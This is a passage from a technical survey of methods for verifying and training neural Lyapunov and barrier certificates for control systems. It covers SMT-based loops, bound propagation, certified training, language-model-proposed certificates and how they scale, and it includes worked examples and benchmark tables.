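Peruffo, Ahmed, Abate and two co-authors turned the loop into a software tool, *FOSSIL* (2021), which finds Lyapunov functions and barriers for systems without a trainable controller. Its successor, *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), also trains controllers. The user supplies the equations, the sets, the sizes and activations of the networks, and a choice of solver (Z3, dReal or cvc5). In the Python interface, the user enters the equations twice, once for training on numerical samples and once as symbols for the solver, and the proof applies to the symbolic version.

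The controllers in the published tests have one hidden layer of fewer than ten neurons, with linear or hyperbolic tangent activations. The loss term that favours motion towards the origin uses the cosine of the angle between the state and its direction of motion. Training pushes this cosine towards −1, the value when the system heads straight for the origin. The term does not depend on the certificate or the unsafe sets, so if an obstacle stands between the system and the origin, it favours driving through the obstacle, and only the certificate loss counteracts this. Another term can discourage large inputs, but it does not enforce a limit.

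Edwards and colleagues tested the tool on 17 benchmarks, nine of them with trained controllers, and ran each ten times from different random starting values. The table shows the safety benchmarks with eight state variables or a trained controller, and the controlled benchmarks that combine avoiding an unsafe set with reaching a goal. The times are averages over successful runs.

| Task | State variables | Control inputs | Total time (s) | Training time (s) | Successful runs |
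|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, no controller | 8 | 0 | 124 | 32 | 7 of 10 |
| Safety | 3 | 1 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 9 of 10 |
| Safety, discrete time | 2 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Converge while avoiding | 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 9 of 10 |
| Reach while avoiding | 2 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Reach and stay while avoiding | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 10 of 10 |
| Reach a given goal, then remain | 2 | 2 | 27.6 | 9.4 | 10 of 10 |

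A run counted as a failure if it reached 25 rounds, or 100 for the two tasks that need a pair of certificates (the fourth and last rows). In most rows the solver took longer than training. Run times varied a lot with the starting values, ranging from 1.7 to 54 seconds for the controlled safety task with three variables.

On two barrier problems without controllers, the new version succeeded in all ten runs of each, while the original succeeded in one run on one problem and five on the other. Edwards and colleagues attribute the gain to a better loss function, better communication between the learner and the solver, and more efficient software.

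The results provide less evidence about control, because six of the nine controlled benchmarks have as many inputs as state variables, so the controller can often push each variable directly. In the inverted pendulum used as a case study, one input directly changes the angle, whereas a real motor applies a torque that changes the speed. No controlled benchmark has more than three state variables. The benchmark with eight is uncontrolled and has linear activations, so its barrier is again a flat plane.

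The journal article *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2026) attributes the limit to SMT solving and reports handling at most eight variables. Network size is a further constraint. Abate also sees an acute need for methods that scale. He describes one alternative that drops the solver and uses the training samples to give a statistical guarantee.

### Piecewise-linear networks

Solvers can treat ReLU networks exactly without using polynomials. Each neuron computes y = max(0, z), which is one of two linear functions depending on the sign of z. If z is known to lie between −M and M, a variable a that is either 0 or 1 can represent the choice:

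y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ma, y ≤ z + M(1 − a).

With a = 1, these inequalities force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. A whole network becomes a list of linear constraints with one variable like a for each neuron, and a mixed-integer programming solver can search it for a violation. Marabou, a solver made for neural networks, works with each neuron's two cases directly and splits them only when it has to.

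Both approaches are complete for this class of problems, so given enough time they either prove the condition or return a genuine counterexample. But as Mandal and colleagues note, the problem is NP-complete, and every known method can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

In their spacecraft docking problem, the controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate has two of 30 each. The decrease condition involves the controller once and the certificate twice, before and after a time step, which makes 160 neurons and about 10⁴⁸ combinations of cases. Bounds on the neurons rule out most of these, so the solver doesn't have to examine them individually.

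The rest of the problem also has to be linear or piecewise linear. The spacecraft's motion over one time step is already a linear function of its state and thrust. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on square roots, so Mandal and colleagues replaced it with a conservative linear approximation. They also replaced the circular docking area, one metre across, with a square inside it that has 0.7-metre sides.

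The controller was first trained with reinforcement learning, then trained together with a reach-while-avoid certificate, using Marabou to find counterexamples. The ordinary form of the certificate succeeded in only one of 25 runs within 12 hours, on the smallest of five starting regions. Fixing the certificate's values on the goal and unsafe sets in advance, and later chaining several certificates together, made larger starting regions possible.

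### Exact verification of ReLU barriers

A ReLU barrier has no gradient at its kinks, so the usual continuous-time barrier condition is undefined there. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), Hongchao Zhang, Wu, Vorobeychik and Clark deal with this by splitting the barrier into its linear pieces.

Each combination of active and inactive neurons defines a region in which B = w · x + b for a fixed vector w. The barrier condition matters only on the boundary B = 0, so the method keeps only the regions that the boundary crosses. For example, B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 is a network with four ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its boundary is a diamond with one edge in each quadrant, so the method checks four regions instead of the 16 conceivable combinations of neurons.

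The gradient is constant on each edge, and the checker must show that every state there has an admissible input with w · f(x, u) ≤ 0. The dynamics f may be nonlinear, so this is usually a small nonlinear optimisation problem, and the result is exact only if the optimiser finds the true worst case.

The corners need a separate check. Suppose ẋ₁ = u and ẋ₂ = 0.5, with |u| ≤ 1. On the upper right edge, w = (1, 1) and any input u ≤ −0.5 keeps the state inside. On the upper left edge, w = (−1, 1) and any u ≥ 0.5 does. Both edges pass, but no input meets both requirements at the top corner, so the state drifts upwards and leaves there. The right condition, given by a version of Nagumo's theorem for sets with corners, is that some input must keep the motion from pointing out of the set.

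This problem arises only with control barrier functions, where each state may use a different input. If the proof covers one continuous controller, the inequalities on the edges also hold at the corner, because the motion there is the limit of the motion along each adjacent edge.

Enumeration works well when there are few pieces, but their number grows quickly with the number of state variables. A network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons can divide a plane into at most 211 regions and a six-dimensional space into at most 60,460. The boundary crosses only some of these, and easily computed bounds on the network's output can eliminate many others before the exact check.

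*SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work during training by adding a term to the loss that favours barriers whose boundary crosses fewer regions. Verification then starts with a simpler condition that implies the real one, and uses the slower test only for pieces where the simpler condition fails. But training for fewer pieces restricts the shape of the safe set, because a boundary with few flat pieces cannot closely follow a complicated safe region.

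Both works verify control barrier functions, not a particular controller.

### A language model as the learner

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural network trainer with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model proposes a certificate as a formula and, if the system has inputs, also proposes a controller. A quick test on sampled states rejects poor candidates, and solvers or the proof assistant Lean check the rest. The model receives any violations and may propose up to five candidates.

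Lean checks a written proof line by line with a small trusted program, whereas an SMT solver searches for a violation. Here the language model writes the proof and uses Lean's error messages to correct mistakes, but it cannot change the statement to be proved. Cao and colleagues accept a certificate only if a solver rules out every violation or Lean accepts a proof. When the solver returns δ-sat, they treat the condition as undecided and pass it to Lean.

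One of their examples has two state variables and two inputs, each limited to between −1 and 1:

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀, ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). In the sign convention used here, the model proposed

B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

The inputs never exceed 0.5 in size, so they are within the limits. On the circle B = 0, the controller lowers B at a rate of at least 1, the damping term never raises it, and the remaining terms raise it at a rate of at most 0.7. So Ḃ ≤ −0.3 everywhere on the boundary.

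All three solvers failed. Z3 cannot handle the cosine, cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds, and dReal needs finite bounds on the variables, but the stated domain is the whole plane. The language model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. The solvers were at a disadvantage in this case, because B = 0 already implies that both variables lie between −1 and 1, and dReal could have run if the query had included these bounds.

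Cao and colleagues assembled 105 problems and verified 81 of them:

| Task | Verified |
|---|---|
| Safety | 45 of 54 |
| Finding a forward invariant set | 7 of 13 |
| Stability | 21 of 26 |
| Region of attraction | 8 of 12 |

The total was 57 with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone, and the two complement each other. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the 81 verified certificates with solvers only, all 41 for polynomial systems passed, but only 18 of the 40 for other systems did. Raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per condition increased the number that passed only from 58 to 59.

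Eighty of the problems come from earlier publications, and the system solved 66 of these. Some of the published certificates may have been in the language model's training data. The system solved eight of the 14 newly built problems, which have five to ten state variables and strongly coupled, non-polynomial dynamics. The lower rate could be due to either the novelty or the difficulty of these problems.

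The selection of problems also gives reason to read earlier claims about scale with caution. Cao and colleagues found 29 published entries with five or more state variables but kept only seven. The 22 they dropped included duplicates, close variants, and systems whose extra variables barely interacted or whose controller cancelled the nonlinear terms.

Fossil 2.0 supports 49 of the 105 problems. It verified eight of those 49 under its own conditions, and five of the eight certificates passed a strict recheck. LLM2Cert verified 38 of the 49. Fossil 2.0's success rates were much higher on its own benchmarks, where Edwards and colleagues used a different network architecture for almost every problem. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from such settings.

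LLM2Cert uses a language model to propose controllers, and each proof covers the specific controller proposed. These controllers are short formulas, and the model is prompted to try constant, linear or affine ones first. Neither the controller nor the certificate is a neural network, and no gradient passes between them. The method is therefore an alternative to joint training for small systems with known equations, but it doesn't verify neural controllers that are already trained.

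## 2023–2026: Bound propagation as checker and as training signal

SMT solvers are practical only for small networks. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, put the limit at around 20 neurons in one or two hidden layers. They and several later groups replaced the solver with linear bound propagation, which machine learning researchers had developed to test how robust networks are to small changes in their inputs. This method computes bounds on a network's outputs over a whole box of states.

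The limits computed by bound propagation are often too loose to show whether a condition holds over a box, and the program then has to split the box. But computing them takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a GPU can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The limits are also differentiable functions of the network's weights, so training can use them directly.

### Lines instead of ranges

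Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it can overestimate their sum. For example, two ReLU neurons that compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) output |x|, which is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron between 0 and 1, and so bounds the sum between 0 and 2, because it ignores that the two neurons are never both positive at the same x.

Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

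ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, which leaves 1.

The lower line can be sz for any slope s from 0 to 1. With a slope of ½ for both neurons, the lower lines add up to 0, the true minimum. With slopes of 1 and 0, they add up to x, which shows only that the output is at least −1. Because the slopes affect the bound this much, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this kind, can optimise them. The α in its name refers to this optimisation, and the β refers to multipliers it uses when it splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases.

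In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. Multiplying by the weight matrix gives an expression in the previous layer's neurons, and the program repeats the step until only a linear function of the state remains. The signs of that function's coefficients determine which corner of the box maximizes it. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, so the program first computes these ranges in the same way.

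Linear functions can also bound hyperbolic tangents, sines and products, so the method covers the equations of motion and the controller as well as the barrier. Li and colleagues also describe an interface that lets dReal users run their existing scripts on α,β-CROWN after changing the import line.

### Bounds on the rate of change

For a barrier, the program must bound the product of B's gradient and the motion ẋ. In the running example, B = x² − 2.25 and ẋ = −x, so the gradient is 2x. On the box [1.4, 1.6], the gradient lies between 2.8 and 3.2 and the motion between −1.6 and −1.4. The largest possible product is 2.8 · (−1.4) = −3.92, so Ḃ is negative at every state in the box, including the boundary state 1.5.

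On the larger box [−0.5, 1.6], the gradient lies between −1 and 3.2 and the motion between −1.6 and 0.5. Their product, −2x², is never positive, but its upper bound is now +1.6 because the bound combines the gradient at one end of the box with the motion at the other.

The program therefore splits the box at its midpoint, 0.55. In the right half, the gradient is at least 1.1 and the motion is at most −0.55, so Ḃ is at most −0.605. In the left half, B is at most about −1.95, so it contains no boundary states and the boundary condition does not apply.

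By the chain rule, the gradient of a neural barrier is a product of the weight matrices of all layers and the slopes of their activation functions. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, and the verifier has to allow for both if the neuron's input can take either sign within the box. The slope of a hyperbolic tangent with input z is 1 − tanh²(z). α,β-CROWN adds the gradient calculation to the network as further steps and bounds the result like any other function.

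Multiplying ranges loses the connection between the factors, as the box [−0.5, 1.6] shows. McCormick relaxation, which dates from the 1970s, keeps part of it. If p is at least p₁ and q is at most q₂, then (p − p₁)(q₂ − q) cannot be negative, and expanding this product gives

pq ≤ q₂p + p₁q − p₁q₂.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q, so linear bounds on the gradient and the motion give a linear upper bound on their product. Using the other ends of the two ranges gives a second linear upper bound.

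The gain appears when the program adds further terms. For the relaxed condition Ḃ + B ≤ 0 (α = 1) on the box [1.4, 1.6], ranges give upper bounds of −3.92 for Ḃ and 0.31 for B, which add up to −3.61. The McCormick line is Ḃ ≤ 3.92 − 5.6x, and the straight line through the ends of B's curve gives B ≤ 3x − 4.49. Their sum is −0.57 − 2.6x, which is at most −4.21 on the box, the true maximum of Ḃ + B. The ranges are looser because they combine the worst Ḃ, at x = 1.4, with the worst B, at x = 1.6.

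On large boxes, McCormick lines can give looser bounds than ranges. Vertovec and colleagues use the average of the two lines, which on [−0.5, 1.6] bounds Ḃ by 3.91, while ranges give 1.6. The lines are worth their extra computation only once the boxes are fairly small.

### Which states the checker has to examine

The barrier condition applies inside the set B ≤ 0, which usually has a curved boundary, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. If it had to prove the condition throughout a box around the set, it would reject many valid barriers for failing at states where they need not hold. Li and colleagues therefore check that every state x in the surrounding box satisfies

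Ḃ(x) + αB(x) ≤ 0 or B(x) > 0.

In words, the condition holds or the state lies outside the set. A separate check confirms that B is positive on the unsafe set.

A small box passes if its upper bound on Ḃ + αB is at most 0, or if its lower bound on B is positive. Otherwise the program splits it. A box that straddles the boundary B = 0 can pass only if the condition also holds at its states just outside the boundary. Further splitting shrinks this outer strip, so a barrier that satisfies the condition with a margin will eventually pass. If a barrier satisfies it only with equality, the program may keep splitting until time runs out.

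This procedure is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN first uses gradient descent to look for a real violation, then tries to bound the whole domain in one pass, and starts splitting only if both attempts are inconclusive. It can halve a box along its longest side, but halving the side that most affects the bound usually works better. Suppose the linear bound contains 0.1x₁ + 5x₂, and the box is 2 wide in x₁ and 1 wide in x₂. Over the box, x₁ changes the bound by 0.2 and x₂ by 5, so the program halves the box along x₂.

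For a control barrier function with dynamics linear in the input, the program also has to try the corners of the input limits. In the example with ẋ = x + u, |u| ≤ 1.2 and B = x² − 1.21, setting u = −1.2 on the box [1, 1.12] puts ẋ between −0.2 and −0.08. The gradient 2x is at least 2 there, so Ḃ is at most −0.16. The mirror-image box [−1.12, −1] needs u = +1.2.

To bound Ḃ from above, the check must multiply a negative input by the smallest value of its effect in the box, and a positive input by the largest. Using the same value for both can make the check unsound. A proof for a specific controller network uses the bounds on the network's output to bound the motion, without searching over corners.

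### Three methods for neural barriers

In *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) verify barriers with ReLU activations. They cover the boundary B = 0 with boxes and check only those boxes. Wang and colleagues had bounded the barrier's gradient and the system's motion separately, then multiplied the ranges. Hu and colleagues instead carry linear functions of the state through the product. When each input has its own limits, they also compute the best input directly instead of trying every corner of the input set, which has 1,024 corners for ten inputs.

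Hu and colleagues report a 20 per cent higher verified rate than methods that multiply ranges, in less total time. The verified rate is the share of boundary boxes that pass. It is useful for comparing methods, but a barrier is proved only when every box passes.

Vertovec and colleagues extended linear bounds on the gradient to smooth activations. Their program starts with the last layer and multiplies in earlier layers one at a time, applying a McCormick relaxation to each product. It approximates the dynamics linearly around the centre of each region, with a proven error bound. The regions are simplices (triangles in two dimensions) because the barrier condition depends on several variables at once, so cuts parallel to the axes suit it poorly. If a region is undecided, the program splits it at the midpoint of its longest edge.

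Bound propagation can also refute a barrier. If even the most favourable bound violates the condition at some state in the set, that state is a genuine counterexample that a trainer could use.

Vertovec and colleagues ran their program and dReal on the same networks, all with hyperbolic tangent activations. Both columns give times in seconds.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
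|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 | 635 |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 | 1,820 |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 | timeout |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 | no comparison |

Bound propagation verified every barrier in the table and was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the ones dReal finished. It ran on an ordinary desktop computer with an older graphics card. The comparison covers only systems without a control input, so it does not show how much faster bound propagation is when the checker also has to choose an input.

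Each region takes longer to check when the network is larger. The Darboux barrier has about 15 times as many weights as the one for Barrier 4, and each of its regions took about 16 times as long. Additional state variables mainly increase the number of regions, which reached about three million for a cart-pole with four variables.

A proof does not require a large network. Peruffo and colleagues had already verified a much smaller one for Barrier 4, in which an aircraft steers around an obstacle. Vertovec and colleagues use large networks because these can certify a larger part of the state space, as they found for Darboux when they compared their results with earlier ReLU barriers.

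*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, LightCROWN. It computes the exact range of each activation's slope instead of enclosing the slope between lines. For example, the slope of the hyperbolic tangent is greatest at 0 and falls off on both sides. If a neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 1, the slope therefore lies between 0.42 (at input 1) and 1 (at input 0).

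For the same neuron, the upper line of Vertovec and colleagues rises to 1.14 at −0.5, although the slope of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1. At the other end, the line falls to 0.77, while the upper limit of the exact range is still 1. Lines are therefore better when later steps can use the state's position within the box, but exact ranges are better when one number has to cover the whole box.

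LightCROWN cannot use that position, because it multiplies the range of the gradient by the range of the motion. Where both can change sign, its published formula adds the two worst cases instead of taking the larger one. The resulting bound is still sound but looser than necessary. On the box [−0.5, 1.6], it is 3.2, while ordinary interval multiplication gives 1.6.

Zhang and colleagues compared LightCROWN with a version of CROWN that they adapted from Hu and colleagues' code. They trained some barriers normally and others on adversarial states, which a gradient search had moved towards violations. The table shows the verified rates with α = 0, in per cent.

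| System | State variables | CROWN, ordinary | LightCROWN, ordinary | CROWN, adversarial | LightCROWN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Dubins' car | 3 | 83.4 | 86.0 | 75.6 | 90.5 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 48.8 | 71.2 | 37.5 | 92.8 |

LightCROWN's advantage is largest on the quadrotor, where it was also faster than CROWN. No rate reaches 100 per cent, here or with larger α, so none of the barriers in these tables is proved. The program reports "UNSAFE" when a box fails, but it may only have used up its allowed number of splits.

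The rates fall sharply as α increases. For the quadrotor with ordinary training, raising α from 0 to 0.1 cuts LightCROWN's rate from 71.2 to 13.2 per cent. This happens because the boxes extend beyond the boundary to where B is positive, and there the αB term makes the check harder to pass. On the boundary αB is zero, so a larger α does not make the barrier any less valid there.

On Dubins' car with ordinary training and α = 0.1, LightCROWN verified 47.9 per cent of the boxes and CROWN verified 50.5 per cent. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' claim that LightCROWN's bounds are never looser than CROWN's, because LightCROWN should then verify every box that CROWN verifies. They attribute CROWN's higher rate to some of its upper bounds lying further below zero, but a valid upper bound that lies further below zero is tighter, so this explanation contradicts their claim. Either LightCROWN's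 bounds are sometimes looser, or the two programs differ in some other way.

### Boundaries that the corner test misses

LightCROWN also has a soundness problem that arises before it bounds the gradient. To locate the boundary, it divides the domain into cells, evaluates B at the corners of each, and keeps a cell only if B is positive at one corner and negative at another. Zhang and colleagues took this procedure from Hu and colleagues.

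The test misses a boundary that closes inside a cell. With B = x² − 2.25 and the cell [−2, 2], B is 1.75 at both ends, so the program discards the cell even though both boundary points, −1.5 and 1.5, lie inside it. If this were the only cell, the program would have nothing left to check and would report "SAFE" for any dynamics.

The test can miss a small obstacle in the same way. Suppose an obstacle of radius 0.2 lies at the centre of a square cell with sides of 1, and B is positive on the obstacle and negative around it. B is negative at all four corners, so the program discards the cell and never checks whether the system can avoid the obstacle. The test can also miss a boundary that enters and leaves through the same side of a cell.

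Zhang and colleagues assume that B is approximately monotonic within small cells. This may be reasonable for the pendulum, where the grid has 600 divisions per variable. The quadrotor's grid has only six, so each cell covers a sixth of the range of every variable.

The fix is to bound B over each cell and discard the cell only if the lower bound is positive or the upper bound is negative. On [−2, 2], B lies between −2.25 and 1.75, so the cell stays. The program will also keep some cells that contain no boundary, which takes extra time but cannot make it miss a violation. LightCROWN already computes an upper bound on B for the cells it checks, so the change would be small. The method of Vertovec and colleagues doesn't need this change, because it examines the whole domain and sets a region aside only when the bounds on B allow it.

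### Branch and bound inside the training loop

Wang and colleagues used a branch-and-bound checker during training. They adapted it from a 2022 method for discrete-time systems with randomness, to which they added the gradient of the barrier and the input limits. Their program works as follows:

1. Train the barrier network on a fixed set of states for 20 passes.
2. Cover the state space with coarse boxes and bound the barrier conditions on each.
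3. Split the boxes that fail, until they pass or reach a minimum size.
4. Add the centres of the smallest boxes that still fail to the training data, and return to step 1.

Like some of dReal's counterexamples, these centres may satisfy the conditions, because a box can fail merely through loose bounds.

The loss is designed to produce the largest possible safe set. At each state, it trains B either to match the distance to the nearest constraint or to satisfy the barrier condition with equality under the best available input. A barrier that does this everywhere is no more conservative than the input limits require. In practice, Wang and colleagues add a small margin, which makes the barrier easier to verify but the safe set slightly smaller.

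They tested the method on an inverted pendulum with limited torque and a barrier of 36 hidden neurons. The barrier passed verification after 240 epochs and 1,214 seconds in total. An SMT-based loop with the same loss had not produced a verified barrier after 100 rounds and 5,312 seconds, and 0.77 per cent of its test points still violated the condition.

The branch-and-bound checker took slightly longer per check than the solver (16.2 seconds against 14.7) but returned far more counterexample states, about 4,000 per check compared with 11. The average time per counterexample was 0.004 seconds for the checker and 1.34 seconds for the solver.

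An unverified neural Lyapunov-barrier method took 585 seconds and violated the condition at 0.0013 per cent of the test points. It also started from a hand-chosen safe region. The verified method took about twice as long on this pendulum, but it produced a proof and a larger final safe set.

The guarantee has two limits. First, Wang and colleagues allow either proven Taylor bounds or sampling to bound the dynamics, and sampling would reintroduce the gaps between samples that the method is meant to close. Second, they do not report that the barrier they trained for a robot with four state variables moving among obstacles passed verification. That barrier, which has two layers of 256 neurons, prevented all collisions when used as a safety filter during the reinforcement learning runs.

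Like the barriers of Hu and Zhang and their colleagues, the result is a control barrier function, so the proof covers no particular controller.

### Training on the bounds themselves

Wang and colleagues use the bounds only to choose training states, whereas certified training uses the bound itself as the loss. Suppose the controller in the running example is u = −kx with k = 0.9, so that ẋ = 0.1x, and B is still x² − 2.25. On the box [1.4, 1.6], the gradient of B is at most 3.2 and ẋ is at most 0.16, so the upper bound on Ḃ is 0.512. The derivative of this bound with respect to k is −5.12. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises k to 1.156 and lowers the bound to about −0.61, so Ḃ is now negative at every state in the box.

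Certified training differs most clearly from training on counterexamples when there are none. With k = 2, the whole box [−0.5, 1.6] satisfies the relaxed condition, so a search finds no violations and the loss on counterexamples is zero. But the bound on Ḃ + B is 1.91, so the checker cannot accept the box, and certified training still has a positive loss to reduce. It can also split the box at 0.55, which lowers the bounds to about −1.40 and −0.30 on the two halves.

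*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li et al., 2024) applies this idea to the joint training of a controller and a Lyapunov function in discrete time. The training data are boxes that together cover the region of interest. After each pass, the program splits each failing box in half along the variable that gives the two halves the lowest total loss. Most of the splits therefore occur in the hard parts of the state space, while the easy parts stay in large boxes.

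The loss has two final terms. The first penalises the worst actual violation that a gradient search finds in each box. The second penalises high values of V at random states whenever too few of those states lie in the certified region. Without the second term, training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

After training, α,β-CROWN checks the networks. It can start again from the whole region or load the boxes from training, which are already small where the problem is hard. The table compares the results with an earlier method by Lujie Yang and colleagues that trained on counterexamples. Volumes refer to the certified regions of attraction.

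| System | State variables | Yang: verification | Yang: volume | Shi: verification | Shi: verification with loaded boxes | Shi: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 25 s | 187 | 12 s | 2.2 s | 458 |
| Path tracking, small steering limit | 2 | 34 s | 10.5 | 17 s | 3.6 s | 14.0 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Planar quadrotor from measurements | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

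In the last row, the controller has to estimate the full state from measurements, so the estimation errors count as state variables too.

For the quadrotor with six variables, the bound-trained networks were about 27 times faster to verify than Yang and colleagues' networks without the loaded boxes, and 80 times faster with them. Li and colleagues report only a fivefold gain for a planar quadrotor, but the current version of Shi and colleagues' paper supersedes that figure. With eight variables, verification finished only with the loaded boxes, though it also had to cover a region 164 times as large.

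Training itself often took longer than with Yang and colleagues' method. For the largest system, training took two hours, but the total time was still the lowest.

The certified regions remain small compared with the boxes that Shi and colleagues studied. The region fills about 1 per cent of the box for the six-variable quadrotor and about 0.1 per cent for the eight-variable one.

All these results concern Lyapunov functions. Shi and colleagues expect the method to work for other safety properties but leave this to future work. None of the barrier papers by Wang, Hu, Vertovec, Zhang and their colleagues uses a differentiable bound as the loss or reports a comparable gain from training. The most closely related work that Shi and colleagues cite may be *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024), which concerns invariant sets with flat sides, not barrier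 networks.

A barrier version faces no obvious mathematical obstacle. The loss needs an upper bound on the violation of the barrier condition over a box, and α,β-CROWN can already compute this with a controller network included. In continuous time, however, the barrier condition, unlike the discrete-time Lyapunov condition, contains a gradient. The products in the gradient make the bounds looser, so training might need more splits.

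### Counterexamples or certified bounds

Gradient search finds counterexamples quickly, even in systems too large for useful bounds, and each one is a real fault in the networks. Training on them also does not depend on how any particular checker works. A certified loss penalises the looseness of the checker's bounds as well as the controller's faults, so it may favour networks that are easy to bound over networks that control the system well.

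Shi and colleagues' results show little sign of such a drawback. Their certified regions were larger than those of the counterexample method on every system where the two could be compared. But the researchers also changed the term that enlarges the region, so the improvement may not come from the certified loss alone.

The main weakness of training on counterexamples is that once the search finds no more violations, training does nothing further to make the networks easier to verify, and the checker may still need hours. Li and colleagues add that this kind of training typically needs a specially designed starting point. Yang and colleagues, for example, used LQR solutions to choose the states that the certified region should include, whereas Shi and colleagues drew these states at random.

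In Zhang and colleagues' quadrotor experiments with α = 0, adversarial training on hard states raised LightCROWN's verified rate from 71.2 to 92.8 per cent but lowered CROWN's from 48.8 to 37.5 per cent. Both checkers were run on the same networks, so how verifiable a barrier is depends partly on the checker. This favours training with the bounds of the checker that will produce the final proof, though the networks may then be harder to verify with a different one.

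The two approaches also work well together. Shi and colleagues keep a counterexample term because it removes most real violations early, which leaves the certified term to tighten the bounds. This combination has the best evidence for systems with up to eight state variables and known equations, at least for Lyapunov functions.

The computation it requires rises steeply with the number of variables. Training on the six-variable quadrotor began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6 per cent passed without further splitting. α,β-CROWN examined another 154 million boxes to check the rest. For the eight-variable system, it examined 2.7 billion.

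## 2024–2026: Systems with more state variables

Even with networks trained to be easy to bound, α,β-CROWN had to check 2.7 billion regions of the state space for a system with eight state variables, and many robots have more. Each extra variable multiplies the number of regions, whereas a larger network only makes each region slower to check. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tried to avoid this multiplication by splitting the problem into parts small enough to verify one at a time.

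### Network size and state variables

Halving every side of a box produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes when there are n state variables, so two variables give 4 boxes, four give 16 and eight give 256.

Vertovec and colleagues used barriers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons for several systems, so their results show the effect of adding state variables at a fixed network size. The number of regions rose from 1,432 for Barrier 2, with two state variables, to 25,446 for Barrier 4, with three. A cart-pole with four state variables needed 3,026,098 regions and 2,147 seconds, or about 36 minutes. Each region took about a millisecond in all three cases, so the extra time came almost entirely from the number of regions.

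The three systems differ in other ways too, but their region counts match those of regular grids with roughly similar numbers of divisions per variable, about 38 for Barrier 2, 29 for Barrier 4 and 42 for the cart-pole. At 40 divisions per variable, a system with six variables would have about 4 billion regions, which would take the same desktop computer about a month. A system with eight variables would take about 150 years.

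Better training reduces the number of divisions per variable but does not change the exponent, which is the number of state variables. The box counts for Shi and colleagues' Lyapunov networks are equivalent to about 23 divisions per variable with six variables and 15 with eight.

The cart-pole result is also narrower than the name suggests. The safety requirement is only that the cart stays within 2 metres of the centre, so the pole does not have to stay upright. The domain covers tilts of up to 30 degrees, and the published conditions do not require the barrier to be positive at that limit. Unless it is positive there, the guarantee ends if the pole tips further.

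When ReLU barriers are checked one linear piece at a time, larger networks have more pieces to check. The exact method of Hongchao Zhang and colleagues also checks the places where pieces meet, and the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially with the number of pieces on the boundary. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) proved that these extra checks are unnecessary for a fixed closed loop. Their program uses interval bounds to find one piece of the boundary, then moves from each piece to its neighbours until it has covered the whole boundary.

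For example, B = |x₁| + … + |x₆| − 1 is a network with 12 ReLU neurons. Its boundary has 64 flat faces, or 728 faces if lower-dimensional ones such as edges and corners are included. Checking only the 64 takes much less work, but in this example their number still doubles with each added state variable.

### What has been verified

The table shows the largest verified systems from several of the methods covered so far. It includes only neural certificates that passed every check.

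| Source | State variables | Certificate | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 | Barrier with 10 hidden neurons | Trained jointly |
| Edwards and colleagues | 3 | Barrier | Trained jointly |
| Edwards and colleagues | 8 | Barrier with linear activations | None |
| Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | Control barrier function with 128 hidden neurons | None; some admissible input exists |
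| Mandal and colleagues | 4 | Reach-while-avoid certificate with 60 hidden neurons | Trained jointly |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | A barrier and a Lyapunov function for each of six vehicles | Trained jointly |

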